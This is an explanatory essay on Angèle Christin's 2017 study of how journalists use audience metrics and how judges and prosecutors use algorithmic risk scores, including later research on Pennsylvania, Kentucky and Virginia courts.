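# Angèle Christin's "Algorithms in practice" (2017): how newsrooms and criminal courts use metrics and risk scores

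## The article, its question and its fieldwork

*Algorithms in practice* (2017), subtitled "Comparing web journalism and criminal justice", is an article in the journal *Big Data & Society* by the sociologist Angèle Christin, then an assistant professor of communication at Stanford University. Christin asked what people do with the algorithms their organizations give them, and studied two kinds of workplace that have little in common, web newsrooms and criminal courts. Newsroom software provides audience metrics, which measure reader behavior on a site, such as pageviews, time spent and shares, often in real time. Court software provides risk scores, which estimate statistically how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, usually as points or a label of low, medium or high. Christin found that the tools had less effect than intended in both places, and that journalists and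 legal professionals used similar ways to keep the numbers away from their daily work.

When the article came out, people were already arguing about such tools, but mostly about the tools themselves. Advocates held that algorithms make decisions more informed and objective. In criminal justice, the argument was that a reliable score would identify low-risk offenders, whom courts could then release, making jails less crowded (Stanford News, *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*). Critics replied that the code is often proprietary and hard to understand, and that algorithms are not necessarily neutral. *The ethnographer and the algorithm* (Christin 2020) recounts a well-known piece of evidence for the critics' side. In 2016, reporters at the news organization ProPublica analyzed more than 10,000 defendants' files from Broward County, Florida, and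 concluded that COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, discriminated against African Americans.

An analysis of that kind can show how scores are distributed across groups of defendants, but not whether a judge looked at the score before deciding. Much of the dispute depends on whether judges do look, because a score that nobody consults can neither correct a judge's bias nor add to it. Brayne and Christin (2020), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, complained that most studies of criminal justice algorithms assumed, usually without data, that police officers, judges and prosecutors follow the algorithm uncritically. The complaint still applied in 2023, when *Ghosting the Machine*, an interview study of judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, found both proponents and critics still focused on accuracy, fairness and opacity. Those technical questions matter, because a biased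 score affects defendants whose judges use it, even if other judges ignore it. Christin's point was that someone also has to find out how many judges use the scores, and how.

### The fieldwork

According to Stanford News, Christin observed five newsrooms between 2011 and 2015, three in Paris and two in New York. Her research on criminal courts began in 2015 and covered four, one in France and three in the United States. She interviewed editors and reporters, as well as judges, defense lawyers, probation officers and others in the legal system.

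*Making Peace with Metrics* (Christin and Petre, 2020), which combines Christin's material with a separate study by the media scholar Caitlin Petre, gives a larger figure for the newsrooms. It puts Christin's share at eight web newsrooms, 101 interviews and more than 500 hours of observation. The newsrooms ranged from established news organizations to online magazines, and the interviewees included community managers and data specialists as well as journalists and editors. The cities and years are the same as in the Stanford account, but neither source explains the difference between five newsrooms and eight. The 2017 article may have drawn on only part of the material, or Christin may later have counted sites where she had spent less time. It seems safest to treat the 101 interviews and 500 hours as describing the whole newsroom project, not the evidence behind this article.

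Stanford News also gave no hours or interview count for the court research, which it described as ongoing. When the article appeared, Christin had done about two years of research in courts and four in newsrooms. The court half of her later paper with the sociologist Sarah Brayne was based on fieldwork in a single midsized criminal court. The 2017 article therefore has stronger evidence about newsrooms than about courts, and its newsroom findings probably deserve more weight.

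Three courts also cannot represent American courts in general. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports that by 2022 eleven states used pretrial risk assessments statewide, as did 228 counties in other states. Studying three courts is enough to establish that a pattern of behaviour exists, but not how common it is.

### Why newsrooms and courts

By 2015 Christin had several years of newsroom research and a growing interest in criminal justice. In October of that year, Christin, Rosenblat and boyd (2015), in *Data & Civil Rights*, surveyed the use of predictive algorithms in American pretrial and bail decisions, sentencing, probation and parole, and juvenile justice. The tools they described use a small number of variables about a defendant, some from the criminal record and some socio-demographic, such as age. These tools differ greatly from the live traffic figures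 used in newsrooms, and the study contrasts the two cases by design. *Algorithms in practice* describes newsrooms and criminal courts as institutions with "markedly different characteristics".

Christin later argued that by comparing algorithms across sectors, a researcher can work out what is specific to each instrument even when its code is secret. She cited earlier studies of science that had used this approach. Karin Knorr Cetina compared a molecular biology laboratory with a high-energy physics laboratory, and Bruno Latour compared France's highest administrative court with a neuroscience laboratory.

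"Algorithms in practice" compares web newsrooms, which compete for readers and revenue, with criminal courts, which are public bodies that decide whether people go free. An audience metric measures what thousands of readers have just done, while a risk score estimates what one defendant may do. If journalists and judges nonetheless treat their numbers alike, the explanation probably lies in something the two settings share rather than in the peculiarities of pageviews or bail law. One candidate is discretion, the room a professional has to decide a case by their own judgment. Reporters expect to decide what makes a good story and judges expect to decide who is dangerous, and in each case someone else has introduced a number that bears on that decision.

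Differences between the newsrooms and the courts are harder to interpret than similarities. Three of the five newsrooms were in Paris, but three of the four courts were in the United States, so a difference might reflect the profession, the tool or the country, and nine sites are probably too few to separate these explanations. A single researcher who brings the same questions to both settings may also tend to notice the same things in both. That problem matters more to Christin's main claim, because the claim is about similarity.

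### Decoupling

Christin calls the gap between the intended and actual effects of algorithms "decoupling." The term comes from the sociology of organizations, and its classic statement is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977).

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations keep departments, programs and procedures because these bring legitimacy. Standard theories assumed that such structures coordinate the work, but researchers who went to look found rules that people often broke, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to control anything. In Meyer and Rowan's account, certain offices, professions and techniques come to count as marks of a rational, modern organization. An organization that adopts them gains support and resources and is more likely to survive, whether or not its work improves. Meyer and Rowan called the beliefs behind this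 "myths" because people take the value of these structures for granted without checking the results.

In one of their examples, which is close to Christin's subject, a company hires economists to produce econometric analyses of its plans. Even if no one reads, understands or believes the analyses, and they have no effect on the company's work, they help persuade investors and customers that the plans are sound. If a plan fails, the managers can also use the analyses to show that they followed a prudent procedure.

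The adopted structure causes difficulty when it is applied to that work, because general rules fit particular cases badly. A conventional treatment, for example, may make little sense for a given patient. The rules may also contradict one another, since the organization takes them from different sources. It could reject the rules, admit that they do not fit, or promise reform, but each of these would lose it some legitimacy. It can avoid all three by decoupling, which means keeping the structure visible while handing the work to professionals and inspecting them as little as possible. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether this arrangement does good or harm overall.

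This idea understandably appealed to Christin, who was studying newsrooms and courts. She wrote that managers often stress how "data-driven" and modern their organization is, while the actual uses of the tools are more complicated, which is very close to the econometrics example. The fit is imperfect, though, because people can also use audience metrics and risk scores to inspect work. An editor can check on a writer with a traffic dashboard, and outsiders can use a recorded score to challenge a judge's decision to release a defendant. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations like these to avoid such evaluation or reduce it to ceremony. A newsroom that pays for a dashboard nobody opens would be a clear case of ceremony. But if the managers study the dashboard every morning and the writers refuse to, the organization is divided internally, and the 1977 paper is less helpful for explaining that.

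Later authors have also used the word "decoupling" more broadly. Esthappan summarizes several studies of American courts, including Christin's, as evidence of "organizational decoupling", meaning that court staff hold mixed opinions of risk scores and some use them more than others. Uneven use is a weaker finding than a gap between official purpose and practice, because some judges could follow the scores exactly as intended while their colleagues ignored them.

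### Buffering and its forms

Buffering refers to the steps people take to limit an algorithm's effect on their daily work, which maintain the gap called decoupling. Christin's use of "buffering" is nearly the reverse of Meyer and Rowan's. They described organizations that buffer their formal structure from the uncertainties of the work, whereas the journalists and legal professionals in Christin's account protect their work from a tool that belongs to the formal structure.

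*Algorithms in practice* lists foot-dragging, gaming and open critique among the buffering strategies. Foot-dragging means delaying, neglecting or quietly avoiding the use of a tool without refusing it. A reporter does this if she has the analytics program on her computer but never opens it. Open critique means saying publicly that the tool is unreliable, unfair or unsuited to the work. A prosecutor might tell the court, for example, that a score rested on bad data. Foot-dragging can go on for years without a manager having to respond, because the program is installed and nobody has complained. A manager may respond to open critique by defending the tool, changing it or dropping it. The same person can do both, and a critic may keep using the tool.

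Gaming is less like avoidance, because the person who games a tool does use it, but changes inputs or behaviour to get the number they want. Esthappan cites earlier research in which court officers adjusted the criteria of a risk assessment until the result agreed with their own view of the defendant. An officer who uses the tool honestly enters the facts as he finds them and accepts the resulting score, whereas one who games it starts from the score he thinks right and chooses entries that produce it. The distinction can be unclear when an entry calls for interpretation, such as whether a defendant's housing counts as stable. It may be even less clear in newsrooms. A writer who shortens her articles because the figures show readers giving up halfway has learned something from the metrics. If she splits one article into ten pages to collect ten pageviews, she raises the number without giving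 editors any information about what readers want.

These categories are working labels more than a finished typology. In their later paper on police and courts, Brayne and Christin named two practical strategies of resistance, foot-dragging and "data obfuscation", and tied both to fears of losing skills and of closer surveillance by managers. Only foot-dragging appears on both lists. It is also the hardest to identify with confidence, because a person who doesn't open a program may be resisting it, or may be busy, untrained or uninterested.

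### What ethnography can and cannot show

Ethnography, the long observation of people at work, usually combined with interviews, is suited to telling those possibilities apart. An organization's records might show that it bought a program, and perhaps how often employees logged in. An observer can see whether the figures come up when editors choose stories, and can later ask a writer why she never mentions them. Christin describes fieldwork as reaching saturation when the researcher keeps encountering the same situations, remarks and practices. Continuing until that point gives some protection against basing a theory on one unusual week.

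Courts are hard to study through observation. The staff Esthappan interviewed said pretrial hearings last from thirty seconds to fifteen minutes, and their most common answer was five minutes. Judges do discuss their reasons aloud, but an observer on the public benches learns only a limited amount about how a judge weighed the score. Esthappan therefore relied mainly on interviews with 27 judges in four courts and added 50 hours of observation in one of them. Interviews are also limited, because a judge who values her independence has some reason to play down the score's influence and may not know how much it influenced her. Christin used both methods, which is better than using either alone, but when a hearing lasts only a few minutes, a researcher must still infer a good deal.

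Other limits apply equally to newsrooms and courts. Ethnographers can study only the places that let them in, and those may differ from the places that refuse. Christin notes that two researchers with the same question but a different age, gender or background will not get the same access or collect the same data. Observation alone also cannot establish what would have happened without the tool. A researcher may watch a judge disregard a score and still not know whether the court's release rate changed in the year it began using scores. Finding out the tool's effect requires comparing outcomes before and after its introduction, or between courts with and without it.

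*Algorithms in practice* ends by calling for more ethnography as a check on "the dominant rhetoric of algorithmic power". Christin later considered whether the method might reach its limits in areas such as autonomous drones, high-frequency trading and online advertising, where automated systems interact mainly with each other. She thought ethnographers would still find people there designing, maintaining and repairing the systems. But the buffering she described in 2017 requires a person who can intervene before the number determines the decision and has some freedom to disregard it, as reporters and judges did.

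## Newsrooms: what journalists did with audience metrics

### The dashboard and the writers who avoided it

In the 2010s, many newsrooms got their audience metrics from Chartbeat, a program launched in 2009 by a company of the same name. According to Stanford News, such software measures the number of visitors to each article, the average time they spend on it, and its likes and shares on social media. Petre (2015), in *The Traffic Factories*, reported that Chartbeat's clients included 80 percent of the most-visited publishers in the United States. Petre spent about five months observing the company's offices and found that its staff designed the dashboard with careful attention to journalists' feelings. They tried to show deference to journalistic judgment, soften the blow of low traffic, and give newsrooms occasions to celebrate. Presumably they did this because they expected some journalists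 to dislike the numbers.

Managers had web analytics programs installed on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow the traffic on their own stories. Editors used the figures to decide which stories to promote or downgrade on the homepage. *Web analytics in the workplace* (Christin, 2015) reports that editors also considered traffic when deciding whom to hire or promote, and that several sites in New York and Paris paid writers a percentage of the advertising revenue their articles attracted.

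In some of the newsrooms Christin studied for the 2017 article, writers did not use the audience-metrics programs, and some avoided them on principle. One writer who had access to the statistics told Christin, "I find it kind of stressful". This is a mild form of foot-dragging, because the writer wanted some peace of mind and, in that remark at least, did not object to the editors' use of the figures.

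What writers said about metrics also often differed from what they did. In an early summary of her fieldwork, *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing* (2014), Christin noted that many writers claimed not to care about pageviews but almost always checked whether they had made the list of the ten most-read articles. She saw this by watching them at their computers, and interviews alone would probably have made them seem more indifferent than they were. She also found that some writers gamed the metrics. At sites where editors pressed for traffic, they resisted by producing one clickbait piece for every five articles, to "reset the scale". The occasional hit presumably kept their numbers respectable and gave them more freedom in their other articles.

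A journalist who ignores metrics isn't necessarily resisting them. For several years *The New York Times* had a policy of restricting reporters' access to metrics, so a reporter there who never looked at the figures was doing what management wanted. Petre compared the *Times* with Gawker Media, a network of blogs that ranked its writers publicly by traffic. Both used Chartbeat. At Gawker the numbers were visible and influential, whereas editors at the *Times* seemed to use them, if at all, mainly to support decisions they had already made. This resembles Meyer and Rowan's example of a company that commissions econometric analyses to make its plans look sound.

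### One newsroom in New York, one in Paris

Christin compared two web publications more closely, one in New York and one in Paris, that used the same software. She called them The Notebook and LaPlace. She published the results in the journal article *Counting Clicks* (2018) and at greater length in the book *Metrics at Work* (2020).

At The Notebook, editors relied heavily on audience metrics and often set traffic goals, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website. *Le public et ses algorithmes* (Bastin, 2021), a review of the book, reports that editors steered the culture section toward television criticism because it drew more clicks than opera. Staff writers cared more about their colleagues' opinions than about traffic, and some ignored the emails that reported how their articles had done. Even these writers could still be assigned subjects that editors had chosen for traffic.

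At LaPlace the roles were nearly reversed. Editors preferred a rough, intuitive sense of the audience, and one said that constant attention to Chartbeat led to choices that "might not be the best ones for the identity of media". The writers called the software "hell" but used it constantly. Some said that high or low numbers affected their mood at work or their decisions about what to report. In Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you*, Christin said one would expect the opposite, since the French state subsidizes the press and American journalism is much more market-driven.

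Christin's explanation is mainly historical. American journalists professionalized early and left circulation figures to the business side, so a writer in New York could regard traffic as the editors' problem. French journalists had long thought of themselves as intellectuals taking part in public debate. They distrusted a large readership as a market pressure but also saw it as a sign that they mattered. Zilberstein's *What Does A 'Click' Count For?* illustrates the difference with an article that gets 10,000 clicks. A New York journalist may see a commercial success unrelated to the quality of the writing, while a Parisian may see proof of having informed the public.

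The two offices also ran differently. The Notebook had clear ranks and rules, which Christin calls bureaucratic power. LaPlace had a loose hierarchy, and each journalist had to work out what counted as good performance. Christin calls this disciplinary power, because people in such a workplace monitor and correct themselves. A live count of readers is an obvious way to judge one's own work when an office has no clear standards.

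The contrast became less clear after a larger media group bought LaPlace in 2011 and repeatedly asked for more traffic. In December 2012, as Christin and Petre recount, LaPlace's top editors sent the staff an email entitled "the battle for the audience". In a second email, they announced individual meetings about goals and a program that would send each writer a monthly summary of their output. The staff replied collectively that they wanted to join the battle but refused "quantitative goals", and they asked management not to send individual measurements. The editors were wary of metrics but imposed them under pressure from the owner. The writers objected to being managed by metrics even though they followed their own clicks closely, which suggests that journalists can watch their numbers without accepting them as a standard of evaluation.

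Bastin mainly objects that two sites cannot represent two countries. He identifies LaPlace as Rue89, whose founders came from *Libération*, a newspaper that had always been at the margins of French journalism. He thinks the results would have been very different at Mediapart, a French site founded in the same year. The objection seems right, and Christin's own 2014 summary strengthens it. She listed a site's size, age, finances, editorial line and management style, as well as its country, among the reasons why journalists react differently to metrics. She found conflicted reactions especially likely at publications with high editorial ambitions and unstable finances, and more striking in France. LaPlace fits that description well enough that one cannot tell how much of its writers' behavior was due to the site being French.

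Reactions also varied within each newsroom. Stiglich, in *Book Review*, notes that writers in less "serious" sections, or without standard employment, had to rely on metrics to prove their worth, while those with prestige and secure positions could more easily dismiss metrics as commercial. Another reviewer, Møller Hartley (2020), in *Angèle Christin*, praised the ethnography but wondered whether the different interpretations of metrics produced different journalism.

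The claim that journalists resist metrics is therefore too general. It describes the writers at The Notebook fairly well, but at LaPlace, for most purposes, it describes the editors better than the writers. Decoupling at LaPlace also differs from the usual pattern, in which managers promote a tool and staff quietly ignore it. Together, the two cases support Christin's broader point that installing the same program does not determine who will use it or how they will interpret its numbers.

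### How metrics became acceptable

If some journalists avoided metrics and others fixated on them, many came to accept them with reservations. Christin and Petre identified five ways in which editors, journalists and software companies reconciled the numbers with professional values:

- They separated good metrics from bad ones. Journalists called pageviews "dumb" but cared when prestigious colleagues at other publications retweeted their articles. Chartbeat encouraged the distinction by leaving pageviews off its real-time dashboard and promoting "engagement" measures such as reading time.
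- They publicized the best cases. An editor at the *Times* called a reporter into his office to show her how well her series on the war in Afghanistan had done.
- They built their own tools. *The Guardian* introduced Ophan in 2012 and the *Times* introduced Stela in 2016. Both displayed much the same data as commercial programs, but the developers had consulted journalists at length, and Stela even used the paper's typeface.
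- They described metrics as democratic feedback, on the reasoning that journalism exists to inform a public and traffic gives some evidence of whether it has reached one.
- They justified popular articles as a subsidy for serious ones. Jill Abramson, a former executive editor of the *Times*, joked that lighter content was there to support the Baghdad bureau.

Editors and senior managers did most of this work. It could also fail, as it did at the sports site Deadspin after a private equity firm bought its parent company in 2019. The new chief executive told the company's editorial leaders that he expected pageviews to quadruple, and the owners instructed Deadspin to stick to sports. Deadspin's editors had used traffic data for years without much objection, and some of the non-sports stories were popular. When the owners fired the acting editor for resisting, the entire editorial staff resigned,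 and traffic plummeted. Christin and Petre call this "overspelling", meaning that managers made the link between clicks and money explicit and offered no journalistic reason for pursuing clicks.

They also argue that hostility to metrics faded during the 2010s. Their evidence is mostly a comparison of other researchers' studies. When metrics first arrived, reporters and editors told interviewers they were deeply skeptical, whereas later studies found growing acceptance and routine use. Since these studies covered different newsrooms, the comparison cannot show how far individual journalists changed their minds. Some who hated metrics may have left, as they did at Deadspin. Still, the change is probably real, since it appears in research from several countries.

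### Crime reporters and the editors who shield them

For *Clickbait Crime News?* (2026), Jonathan Ben-Menachem, a sociologist at Columbia University, interviewed 58 crime journalists, ten of them editors, in 40 American newsrooms between 2022 and 2024. Crime stories usually attract many readers, so these journalists had little practical reason to worry about audience metrics. Ben-Menachem wanted to know how professionals respond when the work they already do scores well on a metric.

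Many journalists still refused to judge their work by audience metrics, partly because of their own or their colleagues' experiences. Some had worked at papers that tied pay to pageviews. At one of these, a reporter's video of a dancing police officer went viral in 2014, and editors then wanted another dancing officer every year. An editor whom Ben-Menachem calls Charles (all the names are pseudonyms) remembered a screen known as the "Hunger Games board", on which each journalist had a box that grew or shrank with their share of the site's traffic at that minute.

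Between 2015 and 2020, many American news organizations shifted their attention from pageviews to subscriptions. Editors told Ben-Menachem that routine crime reports brought in few subscribers, while exclusive and investigative stories brought in more. Reporters already valued such stories, and some were pleased that readers would pay for them. This is somewhat at odds with Christin and Petre's account, in which most of the ways journalists accepted metrics involved distancing the numbers from money, since subscriptions are closely tied to revenue. Perhaps many reporters had objected less to the commercial link than to the kind of story that pageviews rewarded.

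Editors in these newsrooms did much of the buffering between reporters and metrics. Executives gave them numerical targets, which they turned into assignments they could discuss as news. One editor, Elizabeth, said that telling a reporter to bring in 200,000 clicks in a month was "never gonna go well", so she looked for stories that would get clicks and still let reporters pursue what they cared about. Charles wanted to look at the figures himself so that his reporters would not obsess over them. Linda, a police reporter, guessed that editors discussed metrics among themselves and was glad to be left out. Christin's 2017 account describes professionals protecting their own work from the numbers, whereas these reporters could ignore the numbers largely because their editors tracked them.

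Ben-Menachem sorts the reporters' own responses into four strategies. The counts are the number of interview transcripts in which he found each one.

| Strategy | What the reporter does | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Ignores metrics entirely | 24 |
| Override | Openly puts professional judgment above the numbers | 21 |
| Coopt | Makes metrics part of professional practice | 18 |
| Appropriate | Cites metrics when they help and ignores them otherwise | 12 |

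Joshua, a court reporter, avoided metrics so thoroughly that he did not know how to log in. Michelle overrode them by writing stories about prisons even though she knew they would draw fewer readers than she wanted. Chris appropriated metrics, using the figures for a story on police accountability as "ammunition" when arguing for more coverage of the subject. Brian, another court reporter, coopted metrics by listing stories he thought important and then using past audience interest to choose among them. About half of the reporters used more than one strategy. Override and cooptation often appeared together, so a reporter who thinks hard about search rankings may still insist on covering an unpopular subject.

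The counts are only suggestive. Ben-Menachem assigned the strategies after the fact, and his questions changed during the interviews. A quarter of the journalists he contacted agreed to take part. He also could not watch them work, which matters because the writers Christin studied often checked lists they claimed to ignore. He tried to reduce that problem by asking about specific recent stories and usually leaving metrics until late in the interview.

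Ben-Menachem also objects to calling avoidance decoupling, because the reporters in his study often ignored the numbers without the ceremonial compliance that Meyer and Rowan described. The objection seems correct for individual reporters. It is weaker for the newsroom as a whole, since Meyer and Rowan were writing about organizations, and an organization can maintain its targets and dashboards while some of its members ignore them.

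A bigger difficulty for the theory may be that reporters produced roughly what the metrics rewarded, even though they rarely looked at the numbers. Editors took the figures seriously, and crime desks generally met their targets. The tool's influence would seem almost nil if judged by how often reporters logged in, but traffic alone might suggest that it was working perfectly.

### The court beat that lost its reporter

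This arrangement depends on good numbers. An editor called Anthony told Ben-Menachem about a court reporter whose stories drew too few views. Stories on jury selection and opening statements might draw 900 to 1,000 views, and daily trial updates often drew 200. Two stories a week might total 1,500 views, which Anthony called "not sustainable for that position". The newsroom ended the court beat and moved the reporter to a Black equity beat.

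By these figures, 1,500 views was a fairly good week, since two routine updates would have brought only about 400. At that rate, the monthly total would be roughly 6,500 views, compared with the 200,000 that Elizabeth mentioned as a possible monthly goal for one reporter. The comparison is rough because newsrooms differ in size and her figure was an illustration.

An editor can buffer a reporter from a traffic target by assigning a popular story and discussing it as news. Abolishing the reporter's job because too few people read the articles is much harder to describe in journalistic terms. The reporter's own strategies would not have helped much either. Avoiding the dashboard makes no difference when someone else reads it and controls the position. Overriding weak numbers requires an editor who agrees that the coverage is worth keeping, and appropriating metrics requires favorable ones.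 Cooptation might have worked if the reporter had written more, or had used the figures to replace procedural updates with fewer, more ambitious stories, but Anthony's complaint was largely that the reporter had done neither.

The case is unusual. No court reporter in the study described trouble meeting traffic or subscription goals, and another editor named court coverage as a reliable success. Funding also played a part, because a grant paid for the equity beat and the newsroom did not have to justify it by traffic. Anthony said he would like to bring the court beat back and "try it in a different way". Smaller cuts were more common. Journalists in other newsrooms said that editors had used metrics to reduce routine updates on court cases and local government meetings.

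## Criminal courts: what judges and prosecutors did with risk scores

### How a risk score is made

The developers of a risk score decide in advance which facts about a defendant matter and how much. They use a statistical method, usually regression, to find which characteristics of past defendants were associated with a new arrest, a new conviction or a missed court date, and they give each characteristic points according to the strength of the association. An official or a program then adds up a new defendant's points, and the total determines whether the person is put in a category such as low, moderate or high risk.

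Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state introduced in July 2020, uses a scale from 0 to 18 to estimate the risk that a person will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. According to *Ghosting the Machine*, the points depend on age, gender, prior convictions, the type of offense and any juvenile record. A defendant under 21 gets five points for age, and one over 49 gets none. Suppose two men, aged 20 and 50, have the same record and offense, and each gets six points for everything except age. The younger man scores 11 and the older man scores 6, a difference of more than a quarter of the scale.

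Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky used a simpler checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, with a maximum score of 24 points. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces it in full. A pending case added seven points, while prior misdemeanor convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse and the lack of a settled local address added two each. A defendant with all four scored 13, the highest score in the moderate category. A prior felony conviction would have added one more point and made the defendant high risk. Judges heard only the category, so they could not distinguish a 13 from a 6, which was also moderate.

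### What reformers promised and what Christin found

Reformers hoped that such tools would relieve crowded jails, make sentences more consistent and replace cash bail. Brayne and Christin found that advocates of algorithms in police departments made much the same arguments. In one simulation by economists, which Albright (2025) cites in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, letting an algorithm make bail decisions cut jail populations by 42 percent with no change in crime. In actual courts, however, the scores are usually only advice.

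By 2017 Christin was reporting that many judges and prosecutors did not use risk-score tools. According to Stanford News, many doubted the reliability of tools from for-profit companies. One former prosecutor preferred to look at "actual behaviors" and called the data behind the scores "controversial". Christin's earlier work had given some reason to expect judges to follow risk scores, since a 2015 report she wrote with colleagues cited research suggesting that people find a score hard to override. This is plausible, because a judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have to explain that decision if the person is arrested again.

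The two findings are compatible, because a judge may find it easy to avoid reading a score but hard to set aside one she has just read in open court.

Brayne and Christin studied a large urban police department as well as a court. They found both foot-dragging and data obfuscation, which means manipulating a system's data until the system is useless. They attributed this resistance to people's fear of losing their skills and of being watched more closely by managers.

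If judges resist risk scores largely because they fear surveillance, they should object less to a tool that nobody uses to monitor them. Pennsylvania's tool provides an approximate test of this.

### Pennsylvania's unused tool

Dasha Pruss reports interviewing 23 people for *Ghosting the Machine*. Fifteen were criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties, and the others were probation officers and current or former staff of the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission, which developed the risk assessment tool. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Five called it "useless" or "worthless", sometimes with an expletive.

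Much of the problem was the form in which judges received the result. The state legislature had ordered a sentencing tool in 2010. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, which were overwhelmingly negative, and many critics warned of racial bias. In response, it removed the most controversial features one at a time. In the final version, judges saw only a small box on the sentencing form, without the score or the risk category. The box read "Additional Information" for both low-risk and high-risk defendants, and "NA" for those in between.

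Judges received a computer-generated suggestion to order a presentence report on the defendant's background, in the hope that the report would help them find candidates for alternatives to prison. But the judges already had their own habits. Some ordered reports for every trial case, some only for serious ones and some almost never, and nearly half did not find the reports helpful. A report could also take 60 days or longer. One judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks because of a computer-generated suggestion. That objection seems reasonable when the defendant is low risk and faces a short sentence.

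Other judges hardly knew the tool existed. One did not believe their county used it and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. Commission staff said the pandemic had derailed their information campaign, but judges' inattention to training was probably also a factor, since another judge was attending an online training session in the background while talking to Pruss.

Pruss found some of the anxiety that Brayne and Christin describe. One judge immediately said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot", and about half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity. Yet most judges said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, and many wanted more data when they sentenced. A small majority supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process, but only one of the four most enthusiastic supporters regularly consulted this tool. Pruss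 attributes the low use mainly to organizational causes: county habits about presentence reports, the compromises that had weakened the tool, and poor communication with judges.

This explanation is convincing for Pennsylvania. It counts less against Brayne and Christin's account of other places, because before the tool arrived, the Pennsylvania commission had removed most of what a judge might fear about it. Pruss calls the judges' behavior "resistance", but that may be the wrong word, since a judge who has never heard of a tool cannot be resisting it.

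The sample is small and partly self-selected. Of the 86 judges Pruss approached, 17 percent took part, some of them after referrals from others. She thinks these judges knew more than average about risk assessment, in which case other judges probably used the tool even less. Several judges supported her view by saying they declined to take part because they were unfamiliar with the tool. The commission's analysis also found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered presentence reports. An unchanged overall rate could hide more reports for some defendants and fewer for others, but that is hard to reconcile with the interviews.

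### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky's records allow a more direct test of whether judges ignore scores. A pretrial officer telephoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, described the case and could mention the risk category. In June 2011, a new law required officers to state the category. It also recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

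The stakes were high for defendants without savings. In a later Kentucky case that McKay describes, a judge set bail at $7,500 for a man arrested in 2018. He could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, using high-risk defendants as a comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them. Relative to that group, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to get "lenient bail", meaning release without a money requirement. This was an increase of about half over their starting rate of 31 percent. Some of the increase might have come from judges hearing the risk category for the first time, so Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk line, before and after the law. For these cases, the recommendation by itself raised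 the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent over a much lower starting rate.

The same data allow a rough estimate of how often judges considered the risk categories before the law required them to. Defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk got the same recommendation, so any jump in leniency at that line should reflect the category itself. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges considered the category in every case once the law required it, the ratio of the two jumps implies that they had already considered it in about 80 percent of cases. This estimate is well above zero but imprecise, because less than three months of the records come from before the law.

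Judges still rejected the recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered, since an increase of 15 points from 31 percent gives a rate of about 46 percent. The effect on jail was smaller. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by only four points, from 63 to 67 percent. Release probably rose less than lenient bail partly because some defendants who now got lenient bail would otherwise have paid bail and gone home. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and that judges faced no oversight or penalties for ignoring the scores.

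Judges already knew the risk category, but Albright argues that the recommendation still mattered because it gave them cover. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended release. Judges could see without the recommendation that defendants charged with misdemeanors who had zero points were low risk, yet these defendants' rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. This fits Albright's explanation well, although the data cannot show what judges were thinking.

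White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were ten percentage points more likely to receive it.

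A uniform recommendation increased racial inequality in Kentucky largely because of where judges chose to follow it. Albright's 2019 study found that most of the gap came from differences between judges. More than half of the state's counties have very few Black defendants, and judges there tended to follow the recommendation more. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the law, the racial gap shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The Intercept's summary, however, says judges were more likely to override a moderate score for a Black defendant, which gives roughly the impression that individual judges followed the recommendation for white defendants and overrode it for Black ones.

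### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's judges also used the scores selectively, but the defendant's age mattered more. In the early 2000s the state added risk assessment to its sentencing guidelines to keep many low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison and to permit longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. Their measured risk was nearly identical, but the guidelines recommended different treatment. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for an alternative to incarceration were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off were six percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences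 were 34 percent longer. Judges were clearly paying some attention to the scores, but fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for an alternative got one.

To measure the overall effect, they compared eligible with ineligible defendants before and after the state adopted the tool. They found no net change in incarceration or sentence length for nonviolent offenders, because shorter sentences for low-risk offenders roughly offset longer ones for high-risk offenders. Someone looking only at the totals could easily have concluded that judges ignored the scores. There was also no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

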